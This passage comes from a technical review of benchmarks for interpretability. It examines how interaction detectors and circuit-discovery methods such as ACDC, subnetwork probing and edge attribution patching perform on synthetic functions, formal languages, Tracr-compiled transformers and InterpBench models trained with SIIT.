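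The average of 0.92 is probably also somewhat inflated, because Tsang and colleagues chose the smallest-weight rule over five alternatives by comparing them on these same ten functions. They also note that NID can have difficulty when interactions share inputs, as in x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, reused the suite to test a method that analyzes the connections of the whole network. The method starts with no connections and restores them from largest weight to smallest. A set of inputs is "born" when a path first links it, and no other input, to the output, and "dies" when another input joins. The strength of the interaction is the difference between the weights at birth and death.

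On identical networks, this method averaged 0.957 and NID averaged 0.951. NID had averaged 0.92 in its original paper, on the same formulas and with the same network design, so some difference in training changed its score by about five times the gap between the two methods. Liu and colleagues found both methods sensitive to the strength of the penalty on weights. F₂ remained the hardest function for both, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78.

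### Products, minima and long conditions

Janizek and colleagues built two datasets from five independent, normally distributed inputs. In one, the label is a sum of all ten pairwise products, with coefficients ranging in magnitude from 10 down to 1. In the other, the minimum or maximum of the two inputs replaces each product. They ranked the pairs by estimated interaction strength and correlated this ranking with the true one, for the dataset as a whole and for individual samples.

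| Rank correlation | Products, overall | Products, single inputs | Min/max, overall | Min/max, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| NID | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |

The Shapley interaction index is older than Shapley-Taylor and related to it, but weights the subsets differently. NID has no scores for single inputs because it describes the network as a whole.

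The answer key may be responsible for much of the drop to about 0.3. It appears to count the whole term, such as max(x₁, x₂), as the true interaction. That is correct for a product with a zero baseline, because the term equals its second difference, but a maximum also contains main effects. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the maximum is 2, but the second difference is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1. A detector that correctly separated the interaction from the main effects would therefore give a value with the opposite sign from the key's. The Shapley index also scored badly, although Janizek and colleagues could compute it exactly with five inputs. This suggests that approximation error was not the main problem.

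Archipelago's own test used 40 inputs and conditions that hold only when up to 20 of them have specific values.

| AUC | Sum of products | Two long ANDs | Long ANDs, one on baseline values | Short mixed AND plus long AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

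Two inputs of a 20-way AND have a second difference of zero unless the other 18 are all present. If each is present half the time, this happens in one out of 262,144 random subsets on average. An exact Shapley-Taylor index would still rank the pairs perfectly, but summing over all subsets of 40 features is infeasible, and a sample will almost always miss the few subsets where the difference is nonzero. NID has a different problem, because a network's training inputs would hardly ever satisfy the AND if they were random.

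ArchDetect finds these conditions because it checks the two contexts where they hold, but it misses other interactions. Suppose the output is 1 only when features 1 and 2 are present and features 3 and 4 are absent. ArchDetect would report the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} but no connection between them, because features 1 and 3 interact only when 2 is present and 4 is absent, and neither context has that combination. For Archipelago, Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed conditions among more than three features do not occur. This assumption is plausible when the baseline is an empty placeholder for a word, but less plausible when the absence of a feature means something.

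### Models with known internals

Setting a network's weights by hand is one way to avoid doubts about what it has learned. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small datasets with handcrafted networks that each have one specific behaviour, much like unit tests in programming, and includes ordinary networks trained on the same data for comparison. The benchmark scores attribution methods, which rate single features, rather than interaction detectors, but its results are relevant here because several of the behaviours are interactions.

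The table gives the mean squared error of three methods, first on the handcrafted network and then on the trained one. Shapley sampling adds features in random orders and averages the effect of adding each one. KernelSHAP estimates the same quantity by fitting a linear model.

| Scenario | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.002 |
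| One feature cancels another | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| A zero value changes the output | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| AND | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| OR | 0.000 / 0.034 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.352 / 0.180 |

Two further scenarios use other measures. In one, some features have no effect on the predicted class, and all three methods gave those features almost no credit. In the other, the slope of the function jumps, and Shapley sampling's attributions changed least when the input changed slightly.

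The zeros in the third row depend on the order in which the answer key removes features. In that scenario, a switch c determines whether an input x has, say, the weight 1 or the weight 3. With x = 1 and c on, the output is 3. The answer key removes x first, which lowers the output from 3 to 0, and then removes c, which changes nothing, so x gets 3 and c gets 0. Removing c first would have given 2 to c and 1 to x. Shapley sampling averages the two orders, and the benchmark counts this as an error. Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score for giving c no credit, even though c determines how much x matters. In the cancellation scenario, the key removes the features in the opposite order.

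No choice of order solves this problem, because the key has no entry for joint effects. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) avoids it by comparing the summed scores of a term's features with the value of the whole term. On 2,000 synthetic models, the errors of all five methods tested, including SHAP and LIME, still grew as the interactions became more numerous and involved more features.

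### When the network has not learned the formula

A trained network may not compute the formula that generated its data, so a detector can miss an interaction either because the detector failed or because the network never learned the interaction. Researchers usually check how well the network matches the formula only by measuring its prediction error.

A low error is weak evidence that a network has learned the interactions. Janizek and colleagues required their networks to explain more than 99% of the variance. In the dataset of products, the smallest term accounts for about 0.26% of the variance, so a network could leave it out and still pass, although the perfect overall ranking suggests that theirs did not. The problem is worse in the AND scenario in *XAI-Units*. With ten inputs, only one of the 1,024 combinations makes the AND true. If all combinations were equally common, a network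 that always answered "false" would have a mean squared error of 0.004. The trained networks had an average error of 0.001.

A network can also match the formula on all the data and differ from it elsewhere. The inputs in the AND scenario are always −1 or 1, but Integrated Gradients evaluates the network along a straight line between two inputs, which includes values like 0.3. Training does not determine what the network does there. Lee and colleagues attribute the generally worse results on trained networks to imperfect learning, and this mismatch outside the data may be one form of it.

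To separate the two sources of error, Oh ran the same detectors on the true function and on models fitted to noisy data from it. The August 2026 paper uses eight scenarios, each with eight inputs between 0 and 1.

| Scenario | Function | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | none |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ | 3–4 |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ | 1–2 |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ | 1–2, 3–4 |
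| XOR | XOR of x₁ and x₂, plus 0.5x₃ | 1–2 |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ | 1–2, 1–5, 2–5 |
| Correlated | as "Pair", with x₁ and x₃ correlated | 3–4 |

Oh's measure averages second differences over randomly chosen reference inputs. The main competitor was k-SII, a variant of the Shapley interaction index. Each measure's score is the share of true pairs among its k strongest pairs, where k is the number of true pairs in the scenario. On the true functions, Oh's measure averaged 0.998 over the seven scenarios with interactions, and k-SII averaged 1.000. Neither detected any interaction in the additive scenario.

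On fitted models, the averages fell to between 0.86 and 0.91 for Oh's measure and to about 0.94 for k-SII. Oh's measure fell behind k-SII mainly in the "two pairs" and "conditional" scenarios, where several weak interactions are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. In the additive scenario, false interactions now appeared, with a strength of up to 7% of the output's standard deviation in random forests and 1 to 2% in neural networks. Both detectors had given exactly zero on the formula, so these interactions must come from the fitted models. For the correlated scenario, Oh also tried drawing the reference inputs from data points similar to the one under study, to create fewer unrealistic combinations. This lowered the scores to 0.79 for random forests and 0.84 for boosted trees.

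These scores are for single predictions. After averaging over many predictions, both detectors ranked the true pairs first in every scenario, including on fitted models, so the models had learned the interactions. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure, was perfect on the true functions but scored only 0.54 on boosted trees and 0.15 on neural networks. Since the models had learned the interactions, these low scores must be due to the statistic itself. It divides the interaction of two features by the size of their joint effect, so tiny irregularities in a network can probably look like strong interactions between features that hardly matter.

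A second experiment examined how a feature acts in a given prediction rather than which pairs interact. As noted earlier, an OR with both inputs active and an AND with one condition unmet can have the same pairwise Shapley value. The fitted models show the problems this causes.

| Role of x₁ | k-SII values alone | k-SII plus the partner's sign | Oh's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
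| Amplified (AND, both conditions met) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reversed by another feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switched off (AND, other condition unmet) | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Redundant (OR, both active) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The numbers are shares of correct answers. Computing the middle column requires knowing which feature is the partner. Oh's labels don't require this because they also use a measure of how well the remaining features perform without x₁.

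### Formal languages and perfect accuracy

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tried to ensure that their networks learned the true function by choosing tasks that a network can master completely. They trained small networks to recognise strings that obey a simple grammar and kept only the networks that were 100% accurate on both training and test data. They argue that such a network must rely on the rules of the grammar, because no shortcut solves the task fully.

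In one language, the first two symbols of a string must be identical and the rest are random, so only the first two positions interact. In the other, called Dyck-2, round and square brackets must be correctly nested, and each opening bracket should interact with its closing partner. Each invalid string differs from a valid one in a single symbol. The score is the correct partner's average rank when all positions are ranked by interaction strength. A score of 1 means the correct partner always ranked first, and random strengths give about 0.5.

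The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, meaning what the method puts in place of a symbol it removes.

| Method | Identical symbols, valid strings as baseline | Identical symbols, invalid strings as baseline | Dyck-2, zeros | Dyck-2, other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
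| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The two Shapley indices were the most reliable. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail. That is too strong, because each method was perfect on the first language with one of the baselines. But the two methods worked with opposite baselines, and someone examining an unfamiliar model would not know which to pick.

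Part of this sensitivity arises because the true interaction also depends on the baseline. Suppose a string starts with "aa" and the output is 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. With "bb" as the baseline, the second difference of the first two symbols is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. With "bc" it is 1, and with "ab" it is 0.

The bracket swap works so well because exchanging both brackets of a matched pair for the other type leaves the string valid, while exchanging any other two breaks it. This makes matched pairs easy to detect. Even the crudest method in the table, which measures only the total effect of removing two symbols, including their main effects, scores as well as the Shapley indices on this baseline. A method can therefore score perfectly on this test without separating interactions from main effects.

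Perfect accuracy establishes only which side of the decision threshold the network's output falls on for each string, but second differences depend on how far the output is from the threshold. Accuracy is also measured only on strings like those in the data, whereas the detectors replace several symbols at once or insert zeros, which are not symbols of the language. The poor results with zeros on Dyck-2 may be due to the network behaving erratically on such inputs.

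Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after training it further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Because the true interactions were unknown, they checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. The zero baseline had worked worst on brackets, but here it gave some of the best scores, 0.75 and 0.74 for the two Shapley indices, and Integrated Hessians reached 0.58. Replacing both words with a padding symbol scored highest, at 0.76. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either results on small formal languages do not carry over to language models, or they do and RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than expected. Without a known mechanism inside RoBERTa, they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

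## How a known mechanism is put inside a transformer

Training a network on a formula or a grammar determines its answers but not how it computes them. To specify the computation too, researchers either compile a program into a transformer's weights or train a transformer under interventions that force chosen components to carry out the program's steps. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) specifies less of the computation. In its small language model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time, so the units of computation are known, but training still determines what they compute.

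### From program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. A RASP variable has one value at each position of the input. The variable "tokens" holds the input symbols, and "indices" holds their positions, counted from 0. Elementwise operations compute a new value from the values at the same position, as an MLP layer does. Two operations, "select" and "aggregate", move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values found there.

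Useful RASP programs often contain conjunctions. The program by Weiss and colleagues for checking two kinds of brackets ends with one, because both counts must be zero at the end and neither may ever have been negative. A shorter program is easier to follow through the compiler. This one marks every "y" in a sequence that starts with "x":

```
first = select(indices, 0, ==)
start = aggregate(first, tokens)
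out   = (start == "x") and (tokens == "y")
```

On the input "x y a y", the variable "start" is x at all four positions, and "out" is true at the second and fourth. On "a y a y", "out" is false everywhere.

Tracr, a compiler introduced by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns such programs into transformer weights. It builds a graph of the program's variables and works out which values each one can take. It then gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. With the alphabet a, x and y, "start" needs three coordinates, one per possible value. The current value's coordinate is 1 and the other two are 0.

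The first two lines of the program become one attention head. The head gives position 0 a score of 1 and all other positions a score of 0. A special symbol before the start of the sequence gets ½, so that the head reads from it when a selector marks nothing. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, the function that converts scores to weights. Position 0 therefore gets e⁵⁰ times the weight of the special symbol, so nearly all of the attention goes to position 0. The head copies the symbol at position 0 into the coordinates for "start". Every position now contains its own symbol and the first symbol, in separate coordinates.

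The third line becomes an MLP layer. For a function of two such variables, Tracr builds an encoding of all pairs of values, here 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The unit for the pair (x, y) must be active only when "start" is x and the current symbol is y. The toy neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) does this if a and b are the coordinates for those two conditions. The MLP's second set of weights works as a lookup table, in which the unit for (x, y) writes "true" and the other eight write "false".

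So the conjunction is in a known hidden unit and has a second difference of exactly 1. But Tracr builds the nine pair units for any function of two such variables, even one that only counts how many of two conditions hold. A counting program compiled as an additive control would still have ANDs in its hidden layer. Erramilli's control program avoided this because it used only the current symbol.

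RASP also allows conditions to be combined inside a selector, as in "read from positions that hold an x and come before this one", but Tracr mostly doesn't, because of a limit of attention. Adding the scores for two conditions gives 2 where both hold and at most 1 elsewhere, so a suitable threshold produces an AND. An OR fails because positions that meet both conditions score 2 and positions that meet only one score 1. After the multiplication by 100, a position that meets both gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a position that meets one. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no choice of attention matrix solves this, so programmers have to combine the variables in an MLP layer first. The interactions in Tracr models are therefore in the MLP layers, apart from the comparison between two positions that every selector makes, but trained transformers are not restricted in this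 way.

### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the fraction of x's seen so far. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embedding, one indicates whether the current symbol is an x, and one holds the answer. Anyone can see the algorithm by printing the activations. Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, attention is all or nothing, and no two variables share a direction, so there is no superposition. A tool could do well on such a model by exploiting these regularities, so Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar rather than a full validation.

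They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix to project the residual stream into fewer dimensions, kept all other weights fixed, and penalised differences from the original model's output and from its activations at each layer. The program for counting x's worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the compression had discarded the coordinates for irrelevant symbols and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, much as expected under superposition.

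The result was more worrying for a sorting program, where the compressed model sorted almost perfectly but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stored each symbol's target position with one coordinate per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's annotations are no longer exact ground truth for such a model. This problem is especially serious for interactions, because they depend on the choice of coordinates, which a new encoding changes.

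### Training a network to follow a program

In an early form of this kind of training, Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that counts, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. They then trained a small transformer on the correct outputs and the program's attention patterns. The transformer reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns looked like the program's. The similarity shows that the transformer read from similar positions, but it could still have processed the information differently.

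Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and co-authors introduced in 2022, trains on the effects of interventions instead. The researcher chooses a high-level model H, such as a RASP program, and assigns each of its variables V to one or more components Π(V) of the network L. An interchange intervention is patching applied to the program and the network alike. It runs a model on a base input b but gives one variable the value it has on a source input s. Gupta and colleagues give the loss as

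L_IIT = Σ Loss( H on b with V from s, L on b with Π(V) from s ),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and "Loss" is an ordinary measure of error such as cross-entropy. Both models undergo the same swap, and the network pays a penalty if its output differs from the program's.

If a researcher assigns the example program's "start" to an attention head and "out" to the MLP layer after it, the head could still compute the whole conjunction, since at each position it also has access to the current symbol. Swaps during training discourage this. With "x y" as the base and "x a" as the source, swapping "start" at the second position changes nothing in the program, because both sequences begin with x, and the answer remains "true". In a network whose head computes the conjunction, the head's output on the source encodes "false", because the current symbol is a, and copying that output into the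 base run changes the answer to "false". The loss penalises the mismatch, and enough swaps of this kind force the head to carry the first symbol and leave the combining to a later step.

IIT never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so these components can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the high-level model 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The assigned component could compute 3x + 2 while the other two compute x and −x, with the network adding all three. For x = 4, the output is 14 + 4 − 4 = 14, which is correct. If the assigned component takes its value from a source input of 1, the output is 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which matches the high-level model, so the IIT loss is zero. But if only the component that computes x takes its value from the source input, the output becomes 14 + 1 − 4 = 11.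 A tool that patches one component at a time would report all three as important, and two of these reports would be false alarms according to an answer key based on the assignment.

Strict IIT (SIIT), the extension that Gupta and colleagues used, adds a loss for this case:

L_strict = Σ Loss( correct output for b, L on b with U from s ),

where U is a component with no assigned variable. In the example, the swap that produced 11 instead of 14 now incurs a penalty. A behaviour loss, which compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one, completes the total:

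L = w₁·L_IIT + w₂·L_strict + w₃·L_behaviour.

For the 16 main models, w₁ and w₃ were 1 and w₂ ranged from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. The original algorithm updated the network three times per batch, once for each loss. A later version adds the losses and updates once.

L_strict only trains the network's output to stay the same when the unassigned components' outputs on one task input are replaced with their outputs on another. A component that always outputs the same vector passes this test, even if the rest of the network depends on that vector.

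### InterpBench and its checks

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, contains 86 models made with SIIT. The high-level model is a Tracr program for 85 of them. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from the TracrBench collection. The remaining model is given a sentence that mentions two names and repeats one, and it has to predict the other. Its planted circuit finds the repeated name, passes on its position, and raises the logits of all names except that one.

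The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needs. Gupta and colleagues assigned the program's heads to randomly chosen heads in the same layer, leaving some heads outside the circuit. They trained the main models until both intervention accuracies reached 100% on validation data, meaning that the network always gave the program's answer when an assigned component was swapped along with its variable, and always kept its answer when an unassigned component was swapped. For the 69 models added later, these accuracies were sometimes as low as 99.6%.

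Gupta and colleagues then measured each component's effect, the share of outputs that change when the component takes its value from another input. In 11 of the 16 main models, every component in the circuit had an effect of 100%. Outside the circuit, the effects were mostly zero and never above 9%. Networks trained with plain IIT failed this check because several components outside the circuit clearly affected the output.

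To test realism, Gupta and colleagues compared the models with ordinarily trained networks on the same tasks. On the task of counting x's, they compared the distributions of weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence between the ordinary network and the Tracr model was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for the SIIT model. This is weak evidence of a realistic mechanism, because shuffling a network's weights at random would leave their distribution unchanged. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and recorded how accuracy fell. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for Tracr models. It was 0.86 for plain IIT models, so the strictness loss may make models slightly less realistic.

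Removing components gives different results from swapping them. The table shows what happened in six of the main models when components outside the circuit were fixed at their average value or at zero.

| Task | Largest effect, one at its average | Largest effect, one at zero | Accuracy with all at their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 100% | 53% |
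| Copy the input | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Repeat each symbol incrementally | 0% | 1% | 64% |
| Detect spam words | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Classify by emoji | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Zeroing a single component outside the circuit had an effect in 8 of the 16 models. In the bracket task, it could change every output. In the spam task, the expected pattern was reversed, as zeroing the circuit's own component changed nothing.

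Gupta and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the circuits are "not entirely true", but they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The gap in L_strict is a plausible explanation, since zeroing a component also removes any constant vector the network depends on. Gupta and colleagues report that most of these components did have small outputs that varied little. Their example is a head in the x-counting task. However, an MLP layer in another task, whose role they say they do not understand, had an output of nearly the same size and variability, so the constant-vector explanation may not cover every case.

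The last column is more relevant to interactions. In the task of repeating symbols, fixing any single component outside the circuit at its average had no measurable effect, but fixing all of them made 36% of the answers wrong. By the definition used here, this is an interaction among components that the answer key lists as uninvolved. It may be an artefact of counting right and wrong answers, since each component might shift the logits too little to change an answer alone but enough in combination. Gupta and colleagues suggest that fixing many components at once puts the network in states it never normally reaches. The network may also contain backups that take over when only one component fails. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

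The 0% accuracy on the fraction task is partly due to the tolerance, since an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, but that is a large error when the correct answer is always between 0 and 1.

### Several circuits in one MLP layer

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso suspected that SIIT could encourage backup components. They describe a network with three attention heads, two of them outside the circuit. If training swaps only one unassigned component at a time, at least one spare head is always intact. Both spare heads could then duplicate the circuit's work, while the MLP layer after them compares the three heads and discards whichever output differs from the others. The strictness loss would be low even though both spare heads take part in the computation.

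Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore swap each unassigned component independently with a probability of 50%. With two spare heads, both are swapped together a quarter of the time, and the backup fails. The protection is weaker against larger groups, because a given set of k components is swapped in full with a probability of only 1/2ᵏ, or about once in a thousand steps for ten components. Gupta and colleagues used this method for the 69 later models, but the 16 main ones, including those in the table, had only single swaps. Anders and Garriga-Alonso present the backup scenario as speculation, and intervention accuracies with single swaps would not reveal it.

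Anders and Garriga-Alonso mainly wanted to build models for testing sparse dictionaries. They trained networks on several tasks at once because InterpBench's single-task models suit this purpose poorly. They routed the circuits through the same MLP layers but gave each circuit its own attention heads. The four tasks are checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing repeated neighbours, and removing every symbol that has occurred before. A number at the start of the input identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it.

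This design plants an interaction between the task number and the rest of the input, because the same symbols require different answers under different tasks. It also complicates interchange interventions, which can give the network a task number from one input and symbols from another, including symbols that don't exist in that task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced these with valid ones chosen at random.

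The bracket task is a conjunction of two conditions. A string balances if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. Random strings are almost never balanced, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "no". Most random strings also fail both conditions, so swapping the result of one condition doesn't change the answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a training set in which a quarter of the strings fail only the first condition and another quarter fail only the second, so that the f(1,0) and f(0,1) cases in the second difference occur often.

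Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that neurons in the shared layers would respond to several unrelated features, but did not get to test this. They also raise a problem with using the models as a benchmark. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find the expected features, the autoencoder may be bad, or SIIT may not have put the features there.

### What the labels say about interactions

Planting often failed when Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to extend InterpBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. They applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench, then reloaded each trained network from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on new inputs. Eight networks passed, 21 failed, and one program did not compile within the time limit. They also found that one of the released InterpBench models was defective.

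The 30 candidates may have been harder than average, because InterpBench had already used 59 programs from the same collection. SIIT is also sensitive to its settings. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the two intervention accuracies had standard deviations of 8 to 9 percentage points, with large differences between tasks. Still, a researcher who plants a mechanism this way will probably have to discard some models. The check that Tan and colleagues used covers only behaviour.

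Tan and colleagues also dropped 48 InterpBench models that had the same circuits as 8 others, to avoid testing their method on circuits it had already seen. The 56 programs therefore have only 8 distinct circuits among them. This overlap is less surprising given that at least 38 of the 59 TracrBench programs apply one function to each number separately, such as cubing it, taking its sine or checking whether it is prime. These programs all need the same path through the network and contain no interaction between inputs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso, who reviewed an earlier release of 17 models, judged some of the tasks to be "pure memorization" and named five as the most robust.

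An InterpBench label lists the connections that belong to the circuit, but not how the circuit combines its inputs. Changing the "and" in the example program to "or", to XOR, or to a count of how many conditions hold would leave the list the same, because the head would still fetch the first symbol and the MLP layer would still read both symbols. Tan and colleagues apply the second difference to patching two connections, and use it to argue that circuit discovery should consider connections together. However, the labels they use to train and score their method only mark each connection as inside or outside the circuit.

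The programs contain the missing information. A reader can infer from the example program that "start is x" and "symbol is y" combine as an AND in the MLP layer. The interventions support this, since a network that passes them cannot have combined the two conditions earlier, in the head. But they give no detail below the level of whole heads and MLP layers, so SIIT does not determine whether a head combines two features in its attention scores or in the content it copies, or which neurons in an MLP layer combine them.

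InterpBench models also lack one source of interactions that ordinary transformers have. Tan and colleagues note that the models inherit Tracr's architecture, which has no normalisation layers. In a typical transformer, these layers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. The scaling depends on the whole vector, so adding one feature can change the strength of all the others in the component's input.

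A trained network may have no interaction in its logits even when the program contains an AND. For classification tasks, training rewards a high probability for the right answer, and the intervention accuracies depend only on which answer has the highest logit. Suppose the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false" is −3k when neither condition holds, −k when exactly one holds, and +k when both hold, for some positive k. The top answer is correct in all four cases, and the cross-entropy approaches zero as k grows, but the second difference is k + k + k − 3k = 0. Such a network adds up evidence for the two conditions, and the AND arises only when one picks the larger logit. It could still pass every interchange intervention if the head carries the first condition and the MLP layer writes the finished sum.

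The planted interaction can't disappear from the MLP layer of a Tracr model, because the compiler builds the unit for the pair (x, y) directly. An SIIT model has to match only the program's answers, so the step that makes its weights realistic could also remove the interaction. The published checks don't rule this out for a given model, but measuring the second difference of the logits would show whether it has happened. Regression tasks are safer because their loss fixes the size of the output, not just the top answer. Only two of InterpBench's 16 main Tracr models perform regression tasks, and one of them computes the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing brackets, which is additive in the two fractions, so it has no interaction between them.

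## How well circuit discovery recovers known circuits

InterpBench labels each edge, or connection between a network's components, as inside or outside the planted circuit. A circuit discovery method scores each edge, and ranking the edges by score shows whether the circuit's edges come first. The usual measure is again the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit edge.

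A method can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes if the circuit is small. Suppose a network has 250 edges, of which 15 belong to the circuit, and a method has an AUC of 0.975. On average, about 6 of the 235 other edges rank above each circuit edge, so the top 15 can include several edges that are not in the circuit.

Most methods score the parts of an attention head separately, with one score for the inputs that determine where the head attends and another for those that determine what it copies. InterpBench's training assigned steps only to whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues count a head as found if a method selects any of its parts. This makes the scores comparable but discards the distinction between the two kinds of input, which matters for interactions.

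### Four discovery methods

All four methods need pairs of inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer.

ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the vector the edge carries with its value on the corrupted input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the replacement in place, which removes the edge from the circuit. Each removal alters the network in which later edges are tested, so the result can depend on the order. Running ACDC at many thresholds gives the points of the ROC curve.

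Subnetwork probing (SP) trains a mask that gives each component a number for how much of it to keep. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers together, using a loss that favours keeping the output unchanged and includes a penalty that pushes the numbers towards zero. Raising the penalty gives smaller circuits. In the original, node-level version, Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found if the mask keeps the components at both ends. An edge-level version has a separate number for each edge.

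Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what ACDC measures. If m is the vector an edge carries and L is the measure of the output, the edge's score is

(m on the corrupted input − m on the clean input) · ∂L/∂m,

with the gradient taken on the clean input. A few runs of the model give the scores of all edges at once. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the edge, and can be far off if it doesn't.

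EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Suppose a toy neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), with both features present on the clean input and absent on the corrupted one. Plain EAP gives each incoming edge a score of size 1, for a total of 2, although the true joint effect is 1. The gradient is 1 for half of the path between the inputs and 0 for the rest, so EAP-IG gives each edge a score of size 0.5, for the correct total of 1.

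### The 2024 comparison

Before InterpBench, researchers mostly compared these methods on circuits found by hand in ordinary models, where ACDC and SP did about equally well. These circuits are questionable as ground truth. The best-known one, in GPT-2 small, handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting which of two names comes next. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this circuit affect the output more than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer changed 99.9% of the outputs, yet the original study had not examined that layer, and the reference circuit used to evaluate ACDC omitted it.

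The differences were clearer on the 16 main InterpBench models. The effect size in the table is the probability that ACDC's AUC on a randomly chosen model exceeds the other method's AUC on another randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
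| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC beat node-level SP, plain EAP did poorly, and there was no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. The result for edge-level SP looks odd, because with 16 models per method an effect size of 0.54 would normally give a p-value of about 0.7. The paper names an unpaired test, but the p-values fit a paired one, which compares two methods model by model. If the test was paired, ACDC probably had a small but fairly consistent lead over edge-level SP.

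ACDC did not perform best on every task, and every method except plain EAP outperformed it on a model that reports whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. For most tasks, ACDC did at least as well on the compiled Tracr model as on the trained InterpBench model, which suggests that realistic weights make a circuit harder to find.

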